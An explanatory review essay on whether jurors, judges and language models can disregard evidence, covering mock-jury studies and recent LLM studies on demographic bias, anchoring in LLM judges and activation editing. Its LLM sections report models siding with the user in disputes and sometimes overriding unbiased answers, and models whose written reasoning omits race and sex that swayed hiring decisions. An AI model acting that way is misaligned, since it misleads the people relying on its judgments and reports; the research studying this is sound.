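Kerri Pickel's 1995 experiment suggests that judges shouldn't always explain their rulings. Her mock jurors disregarded inadmissible hearsay whether or not the judge gave a legal explanation, but they disregarded an earlier conviction only if the judge gave none. This seems to conflict with Steblay and colleagues' finding that instructions work less well without a reason. A possible explanation is that a reason helps if it discredits the evidence, while a reason about fairness may draw attention to the evidence without making it less believable. This isn't a firm rule, because a 1999 experiment found that mock jurors followed an instruction to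 disregard illegally obtained evidence.

In two other experiments, Steven Fein and colleagues made jurors suspicious of why they were hearing the item. In one, the defence lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing it. Conviction rates fell to about the same level as among jurors who had never heard the item. A lawyer could raise such suspicions, but a judge who did so would seem to be taking sides.

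Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested this remedy and three others, using a case about a bar shooting in which the defendant claimed self-defence. One was for the judge to explain that the defendant's earlier conviction was inadmissible because it was too old to be very relevant. Another was for jurors to promise at the start of the trial to disregard any inadmissible evidence. The third was to ask jurors for advice on how future jurors might disregard such evidence. This drew on research in which customers felt closer to a company that had asked for their advice and became more willing to buy from it.

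In their first study, 322 people each received one of the 16 possible combinations of the four remedies, from none to all. No remedy had a significant effect by itself, and the only significant result was an interaction among all four. The estimated chance of a not-guilty vote was 60% with all four remedies and 48% with none. This evidence is weak because the analysis tested 15 effects without correcting for their number, so there was a better than even chance of at least one false positive even if nothing worked. The interaction also compares combinations containing an even number of remedies with those containing an odd number. Since none and four are both even, it can't show that four remedies are better than none.

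The second study, a more direct test, randomly assigned 624 new participants to four groups. One group heard no inadmissible evidence. The others heard it without objection, with a standard instruction, or with the instruction and all four remedies. Conviction rates did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.37). The odds of conviction were 1.47 times as high with the standard instruction as with the full set of remedies, but this difference was significant only in a one-tailed test of the predicted direction (p = 0.049).

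Both studies have a more basic problem. In the second, hearing about the old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so there was no bias for the remedies to remove. People who received all four remedies convicted less often than those who had never heard about the conviction, possibly because the defence lawyer's closing speech suggested that the prosecution had brought it up to make up for a weak case.

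### How much does the evidence matter in the first place?

Other researchers have also failed to find the bias that courts fear from earlier convictions. *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) reports a series of online experiments in which 1,432 Americans decided whether a man had stolen money. The researchers expected his criminal record to have a strong effect and planned to study how to reduce it. But the record never made a guilty verdict significantly more likely, even when they varied who mentioned it, how similar the earlier crime was, and whether he had been a suspect or a convict. When they tested evidence from an unauthorized wiretap instead, they found a strong effect immediately.

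They then tested four ways to reduce the wiretap's influence. One group of participants was only told to ignore it. A second was told how hard this was and asked to make the effort, and a third was told why a fair trial required it. A fourth could earn a bonus by giving the same verdict as most people who had never heard the wiretap. The interventions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

These results complicate the case for keeping a defendant's past convictions from a jury. Engel and colleagues point out that German prosecutors routinely read the defendant's record aloud in court, and their results give less reason to think this biases verdicts than American lawyers might expect. But earlier studies of mock jurors often found that a record raised conviction rates, and a violent record may have a larger effect than the ones in these experiments.

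### Are judges better at it?

A judge sitting without a jury often has to read a piece of evidence to decide whether it is admissible. Courts presume that judges can then disregard it. A small earlier experiment cast doubt on this presumption. Judges who learned that a defendant had made a product safer after an accident were influenced by this inadmissible fact about as much as ordinary adults were.

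Wistrich and colleagues recruited 265 American trial judges at five educational conferences and gave them written cases to decide. Some judges saw only the admissible evidence. Others also saw an item that they had to ignore, and in most of the cases they first ruled on its admissibility themselves. There were seven scenarios:

- **Settlement demands.** A teacher had lost an arm when a delivery company's truck hit him, and the judge had to set damages. During failed settlement talks, some judges had heard the teacher's lawyer ask for $175,000, and others had heard a demand for $10 million.
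- **Privileged talk.** A consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. On a tape of a conversation with his lawyer, he admitted that he had been too nervous to ask for one.
- **Sexual history.** A student charged with sexual assault at a fraternity party said that the woman had consented, and offered testimony that she was promiscuous.
- **Past convictions.** A mechanic injured by a faulty machine sought damages for pain and suffering. He had convictions for swindling elderly people, the latest of them 14 years old.
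- **A broken promise.** A man convicted of a drug offence told prosecutors that he had helped make methamphetamine and that a 15-year-old girl had tried it. They had promised not to use what he told them, but asked for a longer sentence because of it.
- **The outcome of a search.** A police officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges decided whether to grant a search warrant. Others learned that he had searched without one and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and had to decide whether he had had good enough grounds beforehand.
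- **A confession.** Police kept questioning a robbery suspect after he had twice asked for a lawyer. He then gave a written confession that included a detail they had not told him.

The table's last column excludes judges who admitted the disputed item, except in the search scenario, where admitting it was one of the two answers being compared.

| Scenario | Decision | Judges who did not see the item | Judges who saw it but had to ignore it |
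|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Privileged talk | Ruled for the consultant | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Past convictions | Average award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Broken promise | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
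| Outcome of search | Found good enough grounds | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The judges failed to ignore the item in the first five scenarios, though the effect of the past convictions fell just short of statistical significance. The settlement demands affected the typical judge less than the averages suggest, because a few very large awards skewed the averages. The low demand reduced the median award from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high one raised it from $700,000 to $1 million. The sentencing result comes from only 25 judges. Every judge in the comparison group who stayed within the sentencing guidelines gave the minimum, while 7 of the 13 who rejected the prosecutors' request gave more than the minimum.

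These comparisons change little when the judges who admitted the item are included. Leaving them out could bias the results, since they probably found the item more persuasive than their colleagues did. With them included, 28% of the judges who heard the privileged tape ruled for the consultant, and 17% of those who heard about the woman's sexual history convicted. Some judges seem to have expected that they would struggle to ignore what they had heard. In the contract case, one added the option "recuse self" to the questionnaire and ticked it.

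The search and confession cases are harder to interpret. Wistrich and colleagues calculate that they would very probably have detected a shift of 30 percentage points in decisions caused by the item. For a shift of 20 points, their chance of detecting it was only about 57% in the search case and 67% in the confession case. The results therefore make a large failure to ignore the item unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one.

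It is not clear why the judges did better in these two cases, if they did. Both cases involved constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take attorney-client privilege any less seriously. They suggest that judges may be more careful when an appeals court is likely to check the decision, or may have settled habits for deciding whether an officer's claim to have smelled drugs justifies a search. Judges who knew about the confession may also have compensated for its influence by demanding stronger proof from the remaining evidence. The robber was also imaginary, and judges might find it harder to acquit a real one on principle.

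### Why do people fail?

Trying not to think about something can keep it in mind. Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear, and the students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. The effort also made them think of it more often in a later session, when they no longer had to avoid it. Wegner proposed that people can check whether they are suppressing a thought only by keeping it available for comparison. When people are busy with something else, the checking can overwhelm the suppression, and jurors are busy following complicated testimony and remembering long instructions. But the experiment measured only how often a thought occurred, and a juror could keep thinking about a confession without letting it affect the verdict.

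People may also resist being told what to think, which psychologists call reactance. In one study, people who supported a position largely turned against it after hearing that they had "no choice" but to agree with it. In a 1977 mock trial, jurors ignored police testimony when the judge only ruled it inadmissible, but not when he also admonished them to disregard it. Reactance is a less convincing explanation for the judges who were influenced by evidence they had ruled inadmissible themselves, because the decision to exclude it was their own.

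A third explanation is that by the time a judge tells jurors to disregard a piece of evidence, they have already used it to interpret the rest. The "story model" of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie holds that jurors fit the evidence into a story about what happened, and then understand each piece in light of that story. If a juror believes that a defendant confessed, an ambiguous remark by a witness may sound incriminating. Striking the confession from the record does not undo that interpretation.

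An experiment on gossip shows how such impressions can survive a correction. Some students heard a person secretly working with the researchers criticize a teaching assistant. All the students then rated how nice she was on a scale from 1 to 10.

| What the students heard | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No criticism | 9.33 |
| Criticism | 6.58 |
| Criticism, then a request to disregard it because the speaker shouldn't have mentioned it | 6.71 |
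| Criticism, then an explanation that it was about someone else | 8.09 |

The plain request undid about 5% of the damage, and the correction undid about 55%. Even students who knew the criticism had nothing to do with the assistant rated her lower than those who had never heard it. This may be partly because people invent explanations for what they learn and keep those explanations after that information is corrected. In another experiment, researchers told a student that she was good at telling real suicide notes from fakes, and she put this down to her love of Sylvia Plath's poetry. The researchers then revealed that all the notes were fake and the scores meaningless, but participants who had received high scores still expected to do well on a real test.

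Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, works in a similar way. Once people know how events turned out, the facts that pointed to that outcome seem more important. Earlier studies found that judges were more likely to call conduct negligent if they knew it had led to an accident. The result in the search scenario is therefore surprising, because the scenario required the kind of judgment that hindsight usually distorts.

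Finally, some people may be able to disregard an item but not want to. A juror convinced of the defendant's guilt may think it wrong to acquit him because the police had no warrant. Kassin and Sommers' results fit this explanation well. So does an experiment in which an instruction to disregard evidence changed deliberating jurors' verdicts but not their private beliefs about guilt. The jurors could apparently vote against their beliefs when they accepted that the rules required it.

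Anchoring is the likelier cause of the results in the settlement scenario. A wish to do justice doesn't explain them, as Wistrich and colleagues point out, because judges would have needed some reason to think that the same teacher deserved more money when his lawyer had asked for a lot than when his lawyer had asked for little. Anchoring is the tendency, when estimating an uncertain number, to start from whatever number is available and adjust too little, even if that number is absurd. In one study, people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature after answering whether it was above 558 degrees Fahrenheit. Explaining why a rule is fair may persuade a reluctant juror, but it is unlikely to help a judge who is already trying to ignore a number.

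### Are imperfect instructions still useful?

Many lawyers and psychologists conclude from this research that instructions to disregard evidence are a pretence. In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), Sklansky argues that these critics expect too much of an instruction. Jurors cannot forget evidence on command, but a judge asks them only not to use it. Sklansky argues that people do this whenever they apply a rule that makes some facts count and others not, and that law would be impossible if they couldn't. He adds that jurors constantly revise their stories as new evidence arrives, so the story model gives no reason to think they can't do the same when evidence is withdrawn.

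Sklansky reviewed 33 published studies of instructions to mock jurors. The instructions worked in some studies, failed in some, and backfired in some, and researchers rarely reproduced one another's specific results. He also found that later authors had misreported evidence in favour of instructions. A 1973 London School of Economics study found that an instruction eliminated the effect of an earlier conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Later papers described the instruction as working in only one of the cases, working slightly, or not working at all.

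Some of the studies were also poor tests. In one, researchers told mock jurors to use a defendant's record only to help decide who had robbed a bank. That instruction allowed the inference that the law forbids, that a man who has committed one crime probably committed another. Other studies compared instructed jurors only with people who had never heard the evidence. This comparison can show whether an instruction eliminates the evidence's influence, but not whether it reduces it. Researchers also sometimes treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof of no effect. The same caution applies to the findings on judges who seemed to ignore the search and the confession.

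In most of the studies, individuals gave a verdict without deliberating. Sklansky thinks this makes instructions look less effective than they are, because jurors who reason aloud can remind one another of what they are not supposed to consider. In a 1994 experiment, an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared to work completely for jurors who deliberated but only partly for those who did not. Wistrich and colleagues cite an older study in which deliberation increased the effect of inadmissible evidence, so it isn't certain that deliberation helps, and a judge deciding alone can't benefit from it.

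Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison because of their vote. Sklansky considers this a smaller problem, since comparisons with real jurors have found that the two groups mostly reason in similar ways.

His main point is that an instruction can be useful without being perfect. If the aim is to discourage unlawful searches, for example, it may be enough to make the evidence much less valuable to the prosecution. If the aim is accuracy, partial success can also be enough, and can even be better than exclusion. Suppose jurors treat an item with a true likelihood ratio of 2 as if the ratio were 5, and convict when they think guilt is more likely than not. If an instruction reduces the perceived ratio to 2, they will rightly acquit when the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 30%, and rightly convict when it puts it at 40%. Excluding the item would lead them to acquit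 in both cases.

A judge cannot tell how far an instruction to disregard evidence will move a particular jury. The instruction may leave the evidence's influence almost intact or increase it. Some mock jurors overcorrect and treat the side that objected more favourably than if they had never heard the evidence. Excluding the evidence beforehand is more predictable, at least in preventing jurors from using it directly.

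None of these experiments measured whether verdicts became more accurate, because an invented trial usually has no true answer. They show how well people can follow an instruction to ignore information, which is what matters for an extrinsic exclusion. For an intrinsic exclusion, a court also needs to know whether the information leads people to the wrong verdict. The students who relied on the illegal wiretap disobeyed the judge, but they may have been more likely to be right if the man had incriminated himself on the phone.

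## Can a language model ignore what it has been shown?

Researchers can test whether a language model is able to ignore an item by putting the same question to a copy whose context never contained it. The copy's answer is the blinded baseline, and a model that could disregard the item would match it in every case. Jurors can't unhear a confession, so psychologists compare groups of jurors, which shows how an item changes verdicts on average but not whether it changed any one person's vote. Models have mostly failed to match the baseline, and in one experiment telling them to ignore a detail moved their answers further from it. Warnings that explained why an item was unreliable worked better.

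### Sixty-five decisions about race and sex

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) used 65 short scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" is always the answer the person would want. Each scenario came in eight versions, which described the person as a man or a woman and as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version, the blinded baseline, left out race and sex and used "they" throughout. The paper tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

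Rather than count the yes answers, the researchers measured how strongly each model leaned towards yes. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" equals the natural logarithm of the odds of yes:

log [P(yes) / P(no)].

A difference of 0 means even odds, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A model that starts at even odds and moves 1.34 logits towards yes ends up with a 79% probability of yes. If it moves 3.85 logits, the probability is 98%.

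| What the user added to the question | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from blinded baseline, in logits | GPT-4.1: average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A copy of the scenario without race or sex, and a request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

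Every instruction moved the answers further from the baseline, and asking the models to answer as if they didn't know moved them furthest. A distance of 5.46 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 235, and 9.24 logits by a factor of about 10,000. Even a clean copy of the scenario didn't help while the original was still in the conversation.

Yet the instructions did reduce the average differences between groups. Both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions, but after they received the clean copy, neither race nor sex significantly affected their answers. The gap between groups can shrink even while a model's answers move further from those of its blinded copy. Suppose a blinded model gives a loan applicant a 60% chance of approval, and a model that knows the applicant's sex gives women 65% and men 55%. If an instruction makes it give everyone 95%, the gap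 disappears, but its answers are now 35 points from the blinded model's instead of 5. Similarly, when told to ignore race and sex, both models became more inclined to say yes than their blinded copies.

In some scenarios the instruction reversed a bias. GPT-4.1 originally favoured men for a scholarship by an average of 0.67 logits, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without being told the applicant's race and sex.

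A lender that wants to treat groups equally will care most about the gap between them. A court that tells a factfinder to disregard a confession wants the verdict the factfinder would have reached without it, so the distance from that baseline matters more.

The distances probably overstate the problem. A large distance need not mean many changed decisions, because the answer is yes at both 5 logits and 14. The baseline also came from a single set of 65 plain questions with no instruction. Adding any sentence to a prompt can shift the answer, so some of the extra distance may come from the wording of the instructions rather than from a failure to set race and sex aside.

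### Sixty disputes with the user on one side

Language models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes between two parties, such as roommates who disagree about washing up. Every prompt contained both parties' full accounts, one labelled as the user's side and the other as the opponent's. They then swapped the labels. A model that judged only the content would support the same party either way.

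Swapping the labels changed Qwen's support for a party by an average of 16.1 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, and no instruction brought its bias below 11 logits. GPT-4.1 also usually remained biased towards the user, by 2.5 to 6.6 logits. When told not to be sycophantic, however, it overcorrected, as some mock jurors do, and became biased against the user by 5.9 logits.

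### Asking a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a model can consult a copy of itself that has never seen the evidence. Christian and Mazor gave each of the two models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself and reading the answer. To use the tool well, a model has to rewrite the question without the detail it is supposed to ignore.

The models used the tool only some of the time. When told to ignore race and sex, Qwen queried a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing, Qwen queried a copy in 8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 35%. They almost never used the tool when told not to discriminate. Their rewritten queries also did not always hide the person's sex. When told to ignore race and sex, GPT-4.1 never stated either outright, but its pronouns revealed the person's sex in a third of its queries. Qwen's pronouns revealed it in 78%.

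The researchers then removed this difficulty by supplying answers from correctly blinded copies. Both models usually adopted those answers. Race and sex no longer had a significant effect, and the average distance from the baseline was smaller than with no instruction.

In the disputes, the blinded copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q" and wasn't told which was the user. GPT-4.1 overrode the copy in 24% of cases when the copy sided against the user, and in 17% when it sided with the user. For Qwen, the reported rates are 11% and 6%, but its reported overall rate is 15%, which is higher than both, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. Both models still ended up biased towards the user, though much less than with instructions alone.

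Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had seen an unbiased answer and gave a different one. The evidence for this is limited, because GPT-4.1 also overrode many answers that favoured the user, and only the difference of 7 percentage points suggests sycophancy. The experiment does show that a blinded answer loses some of its value if an informed model makes the final decision. An operator who can prepare the blinded prompt could use the blinded copy's answer directly.

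### Earlier scores that should not count

Companies increasingly use language models as judges to grade other models' writing. If a text scores too low, it often goes back for revision, and the judge grades the next version with the old score still in its context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight judges could grade independently of such scores. Each judge graded the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also presented the text as a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score that the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. About 185,000 of the study's 192,000 calls returned a usable score.

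| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

All eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw an earlier score, though the tiny change for Llama-3.1-8B could easily be chance. The effect was weakest when the judges reviewed code.

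The researchers call this anchoring, but it may differ from anchoring in people, whose estimates follow the number they have seen. For one piece of creative writing, chosen because the effect was strong, GPT-4.1's probability of awarding a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero when it was shown an earlier score, and it hardly mattered whether that score was 1 or 3.9. The judge seems to have reacted to learning that the text had failed before. That would be sensible if the earlier score were real, and nobody had told the judges that the scores were random. The experiment therefore shows that the judges were not independent of the earlier scores, but it does not show that they reasoned badly.

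### Why did a warning help with labels but not with scores?

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning on GPT-4.1, using a single summary. The warning told the judge to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision records, and said these "MUST NOT influence your judgment". They also tried asking the judge to analyse the text step by step before scoring it.

| Prompt | Score without the revision record | Score with it | Shift |
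|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With the warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| With step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

The warning didn't reduce the shift, and the step-by-step analysis made it larger. But the warning raised the score from 4.25 to 4.50 even when there was nothing to disregard. The warned judge's 4.04 is therefore better compared with the 4.50 from a blinded judge that received the same warning, because those two prompts differ only in the revision record. Comparing it with the standard blinded score of 4.25 would make the warning appear to have halved the problem. Christian and Mazor's instructions would need the same kind of baseline to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of race and sex.

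The second test used messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. Human reviewers had sorted the messages into three categories. GPT-4.1 labelled 76.3% of 219 messages correctly, but only 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier check. When the warning was added, it labelled 74.4% correctly, with or without the wrong label. But with so few messages, the wrong label's true effect on accuracy despite the warning could be anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of almost 5.

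Although the average did not change, some individual answers did. GPT-4.1 labelled 163 messages correctly when it had the warning but no earlier label. Adding the wrong label made it switch to that label for seven of them, or 4.3%. Other answers changed from wrong to right and offset these errors. The warning was less effective on a separate set of 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong. Seeing the classifier's wrong label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 22% to 11% without the warning, and from 30% to 23% with it.

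The two tests' results may differ partly because of how the tests measure influence. A weak influence would shift a score by a few tenths of a point without changing most labels, which have no intermediate values. The score test also used only one text, which might be unusual.

Another explanation fits the details better, which is that the warning stops the judge from following the content of an earlier verdict but not from reacting to its presence. Under the standard prompt, each extra point in the earlier score raised the summary's new score by about 0.27. The warning removed that relationship entirely, but the new score still dropped, whatever the earlier score was. In the labelling test, most of the harm came from the content of the earlier label, which pulled the judge towards one particular wrong answer. A warning that worked this way would therefore help with labels and fail with scores.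 Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant records out of the prompt where possible, and checking any warning on the particular model and task.

### Warnings that give a reason

Newer judges responded well to a warning about an unreliable record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four models check answers that cited technical standards for the internet, some of which had been replaced by later ones. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards, which were often enough to work out that one had replaced the other, and a line from a record of replacements. For 24 outdated standards, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the standard as still in force.

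| Judge | Errors caught with no record | With the wrong line | With the wrong line and a warning that the record was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 |

The first column is a blinded baseline. After the warning, three of the four judges returned to that baseline or very close to it, though Claude had lost too few catches for its recovery to be statistically significant. Describing the line as an unverified note from an automated system worked about as well as the warning for GPT-5.5 and Claude, and somewhat less well for Gemini.

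The warning also brought back the judges' old mistakes. The researchers had included 48 standards that a later document had updated but not replaced. Without the record, GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of them outdated. With the record, which was correct about these standards, it called none of them outdated, but with the warning added, it again called eight outdated. GPT-5.5 had apparently stopped using the record altogether, when ideally it would have trusted the record only in some cases.

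Shah and colleagues' warning gave the judges a reason to doubt the item, much as Kassin and Sommers's judge did when he told mock jurors that the recording was inaudible. The judges could also rely on the documents themselves. Christian and Mazor's models were older and were simply told to ignore something. All of these differences would make it easier for Shah and colleagues' judges to ignore the item, so it isn't clear which mattered most. An honest warning of this kind suits only unreliable information, so it would seldom help with an extrinsic exclusion.

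### What happens inside the model

Wegner's white bear experiment suggested that people have to keep a thought available to suppress it. Two groups of researchers have looked for something similar inside language models.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for short descriptions, such as one of an arctic environment. In some prompts they told it to include a white bear, in others they told it not to mention one, and in the rest they left bears out. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

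The model never used the forbidden words when told not to, but used them 10% of the time when the prompt didn't mention them. Even when the model avoided the words, the probe could still detect the forbidden concept. At the layer where the contrast was greatest, the probe's average score was 0.79 out of 1 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.16 when the prompt didn't mention it. In general, the concept was easiest to detect when the model had to include it, somewhat harder when the model had to avoid it, and much harder when the prompt didn't mention it. Two other small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, showed the same order. This effect is weaker than the one in people, because forbidding a concept generally made it less detectable than asking for it did.

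When told not to mention a concept, models wrote text that was slightly closer in meaning to it than text they wrote without the instruction. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, measured probabilities instead. They gave nine openly available models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text, and checked how likely each model was to produce X next. In most of the models, the instruction made X more likely, at least at first. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest, which showed little or no increase. The researchers also switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, one at a time. Of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at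 least 80% of the effect.

A prompt that forbids a word has to contain it, and language models tend to repeat words they have just seen. Mann and colleagues' main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text. Some of the rebound may therefore be ordinary repetition, unrelated to the prohibition. Ramnauth and Scassellati partly avoided this problem by also forbidding concepts by description rather than by name, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probe could detect concepts forbidden this way too.

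Both studies tested whether a model can avoid saying a word, so neither shows that a model can't disregard evidence. A juror could avoid mentioning a confession while still relying on it. A model might also represent a confession in its activations without the confession affecting its verdict. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. To show that the remaining trace affects the answer, researchers would have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

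### The order of the evidence

The order of evidence can influence a verdict, but it can't be withheld, because evidence has to be presented in some order. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, and in half the trials they also gave a rating after the first passage. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those that Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had given the same cases in an earlier study.

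| Who rated the cases | Number of ratings | Average guilt, incriminating passage first | Average guilt, incriminating passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. GPT-5.2, the newer model, was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o or people. Three other prompts asked the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the answer. Asking for careful reasoning reduced the order effect in GPT-4o by 0.32 points, but asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased the effect by 0.39 points. None of the prompts eliminated it in either model.

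GPT-4o also gave higher final ratings when it had already given an early one, whichever passage came first. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may have been anchoring on its earlier answer, though they didn't test this. An operator who wants a first impression before the model sees the rest of a file could get it from a separate copy of the model. They could also run each case in both orders and average the results, which would cancel the effect of order without instructing the model to resist it.

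### Training a model to ignore a cue

Instructions are meant to change how a model treats information in one conversation. A developer can instead train the model to ignore certain kinds of information. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with claims about what most people think.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions with two options and added a line such as "90% of people choose A", which pointed to the right answer in half the questions and the wrong one in the other half. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a high reward. Correct answers earned a reward. A model lost points for following the line to a wrong answer, but it got no extra credit for agreeing with the line when it was right. Since the line was right only half the time, the model could gain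 nothing by following it.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy without the line | When the line was right | When the line was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| With a prompt warning against bias | 75.4% | 73.4% | 64.9% |
| Trained to imitate good answers | 82.0% | 85.2% | 80.5% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |

The prompt made this model less accurate in every condition, although a similar prompt helped a smaller model resist wrong lines. Reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy throughout. After this training, a wrong line lowered the model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point instead of 7, but a right line still raised it by 7 or 8 points. A model that ignored the line would score the same in all three columns. These figures suggest the model learned to avoid being misled more than it learned to ignore the line, though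 the test used only 432 questions.

The even split was important, because when Wang and colleagues trained a model only on lines that pointed to the wrong answer, it learned to go against the crowd and changed its answer more often when the crowd was right. Balanced training also made the model more resistant to some other kinds of cue. It raised accuracy from 46% to 85% when irrelevant text favoured the wrong answer. The gain was much smaller when the prompt claimed that experts favoured the wrong answer, and there was none for the order in which the options appeared. Wang and colleagues didn't test anchoring on numbers.

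Training on an even split teaches the model to treat a cue as if its likelihood ratio were 1. That is correct for an invented opinion poll, but an earlier conviction may have a ratio of 2, so a model trained this way would learn to ignore real evidence. That could be right for an extrinsic exclusion. If the aim is accuracy, it would make more sense to train on cases where convictions appear as often as they do in reality, so that the model learns how much weight to give them.

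### Editing what the model represents

Another method is to change the model's activations while it runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* after finding that instructions against bias failed in realistic hiring tasks.

Researchers gave models pairs of job applications that differed only in signs of race or sex, along with instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple prompts. When the researchers added details such as the company's name and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The bias favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. It appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even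 for 63 applications where changing one of them had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks worked with four open models. They ran each on texts about people of different races and compared its average activations for the two groups. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. The midpoint between the groups on this line is b. At each layer, the software replaces every activation v with

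v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

This moves the activation to the midpoint along the race direction and changes nothing else about it. The same was done for sex.

The differences between groups were below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. The method also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. Replacing names with codes would leave that clue in place. The method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

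Only someone with access to a model's internal computation can use this method, which rules out most customers of commercial models. Karvonen and Marks also measured gaps between groups rather than each answer's distance from a blinded baseline, and Christian and Mazor's results show that closing those gaps doesn't guarantee that each answer will be close to the baseline. Somewhat reassuringly, where a model had shown no bias, the editing changed its overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. Race and sex are also unusually easy to target because they come up constantly in training data. It is not yet known whether anyone can find and remove a direction for a fact about a single case, such as that the defendant confessed.

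### Inadmissible evidence and newer models

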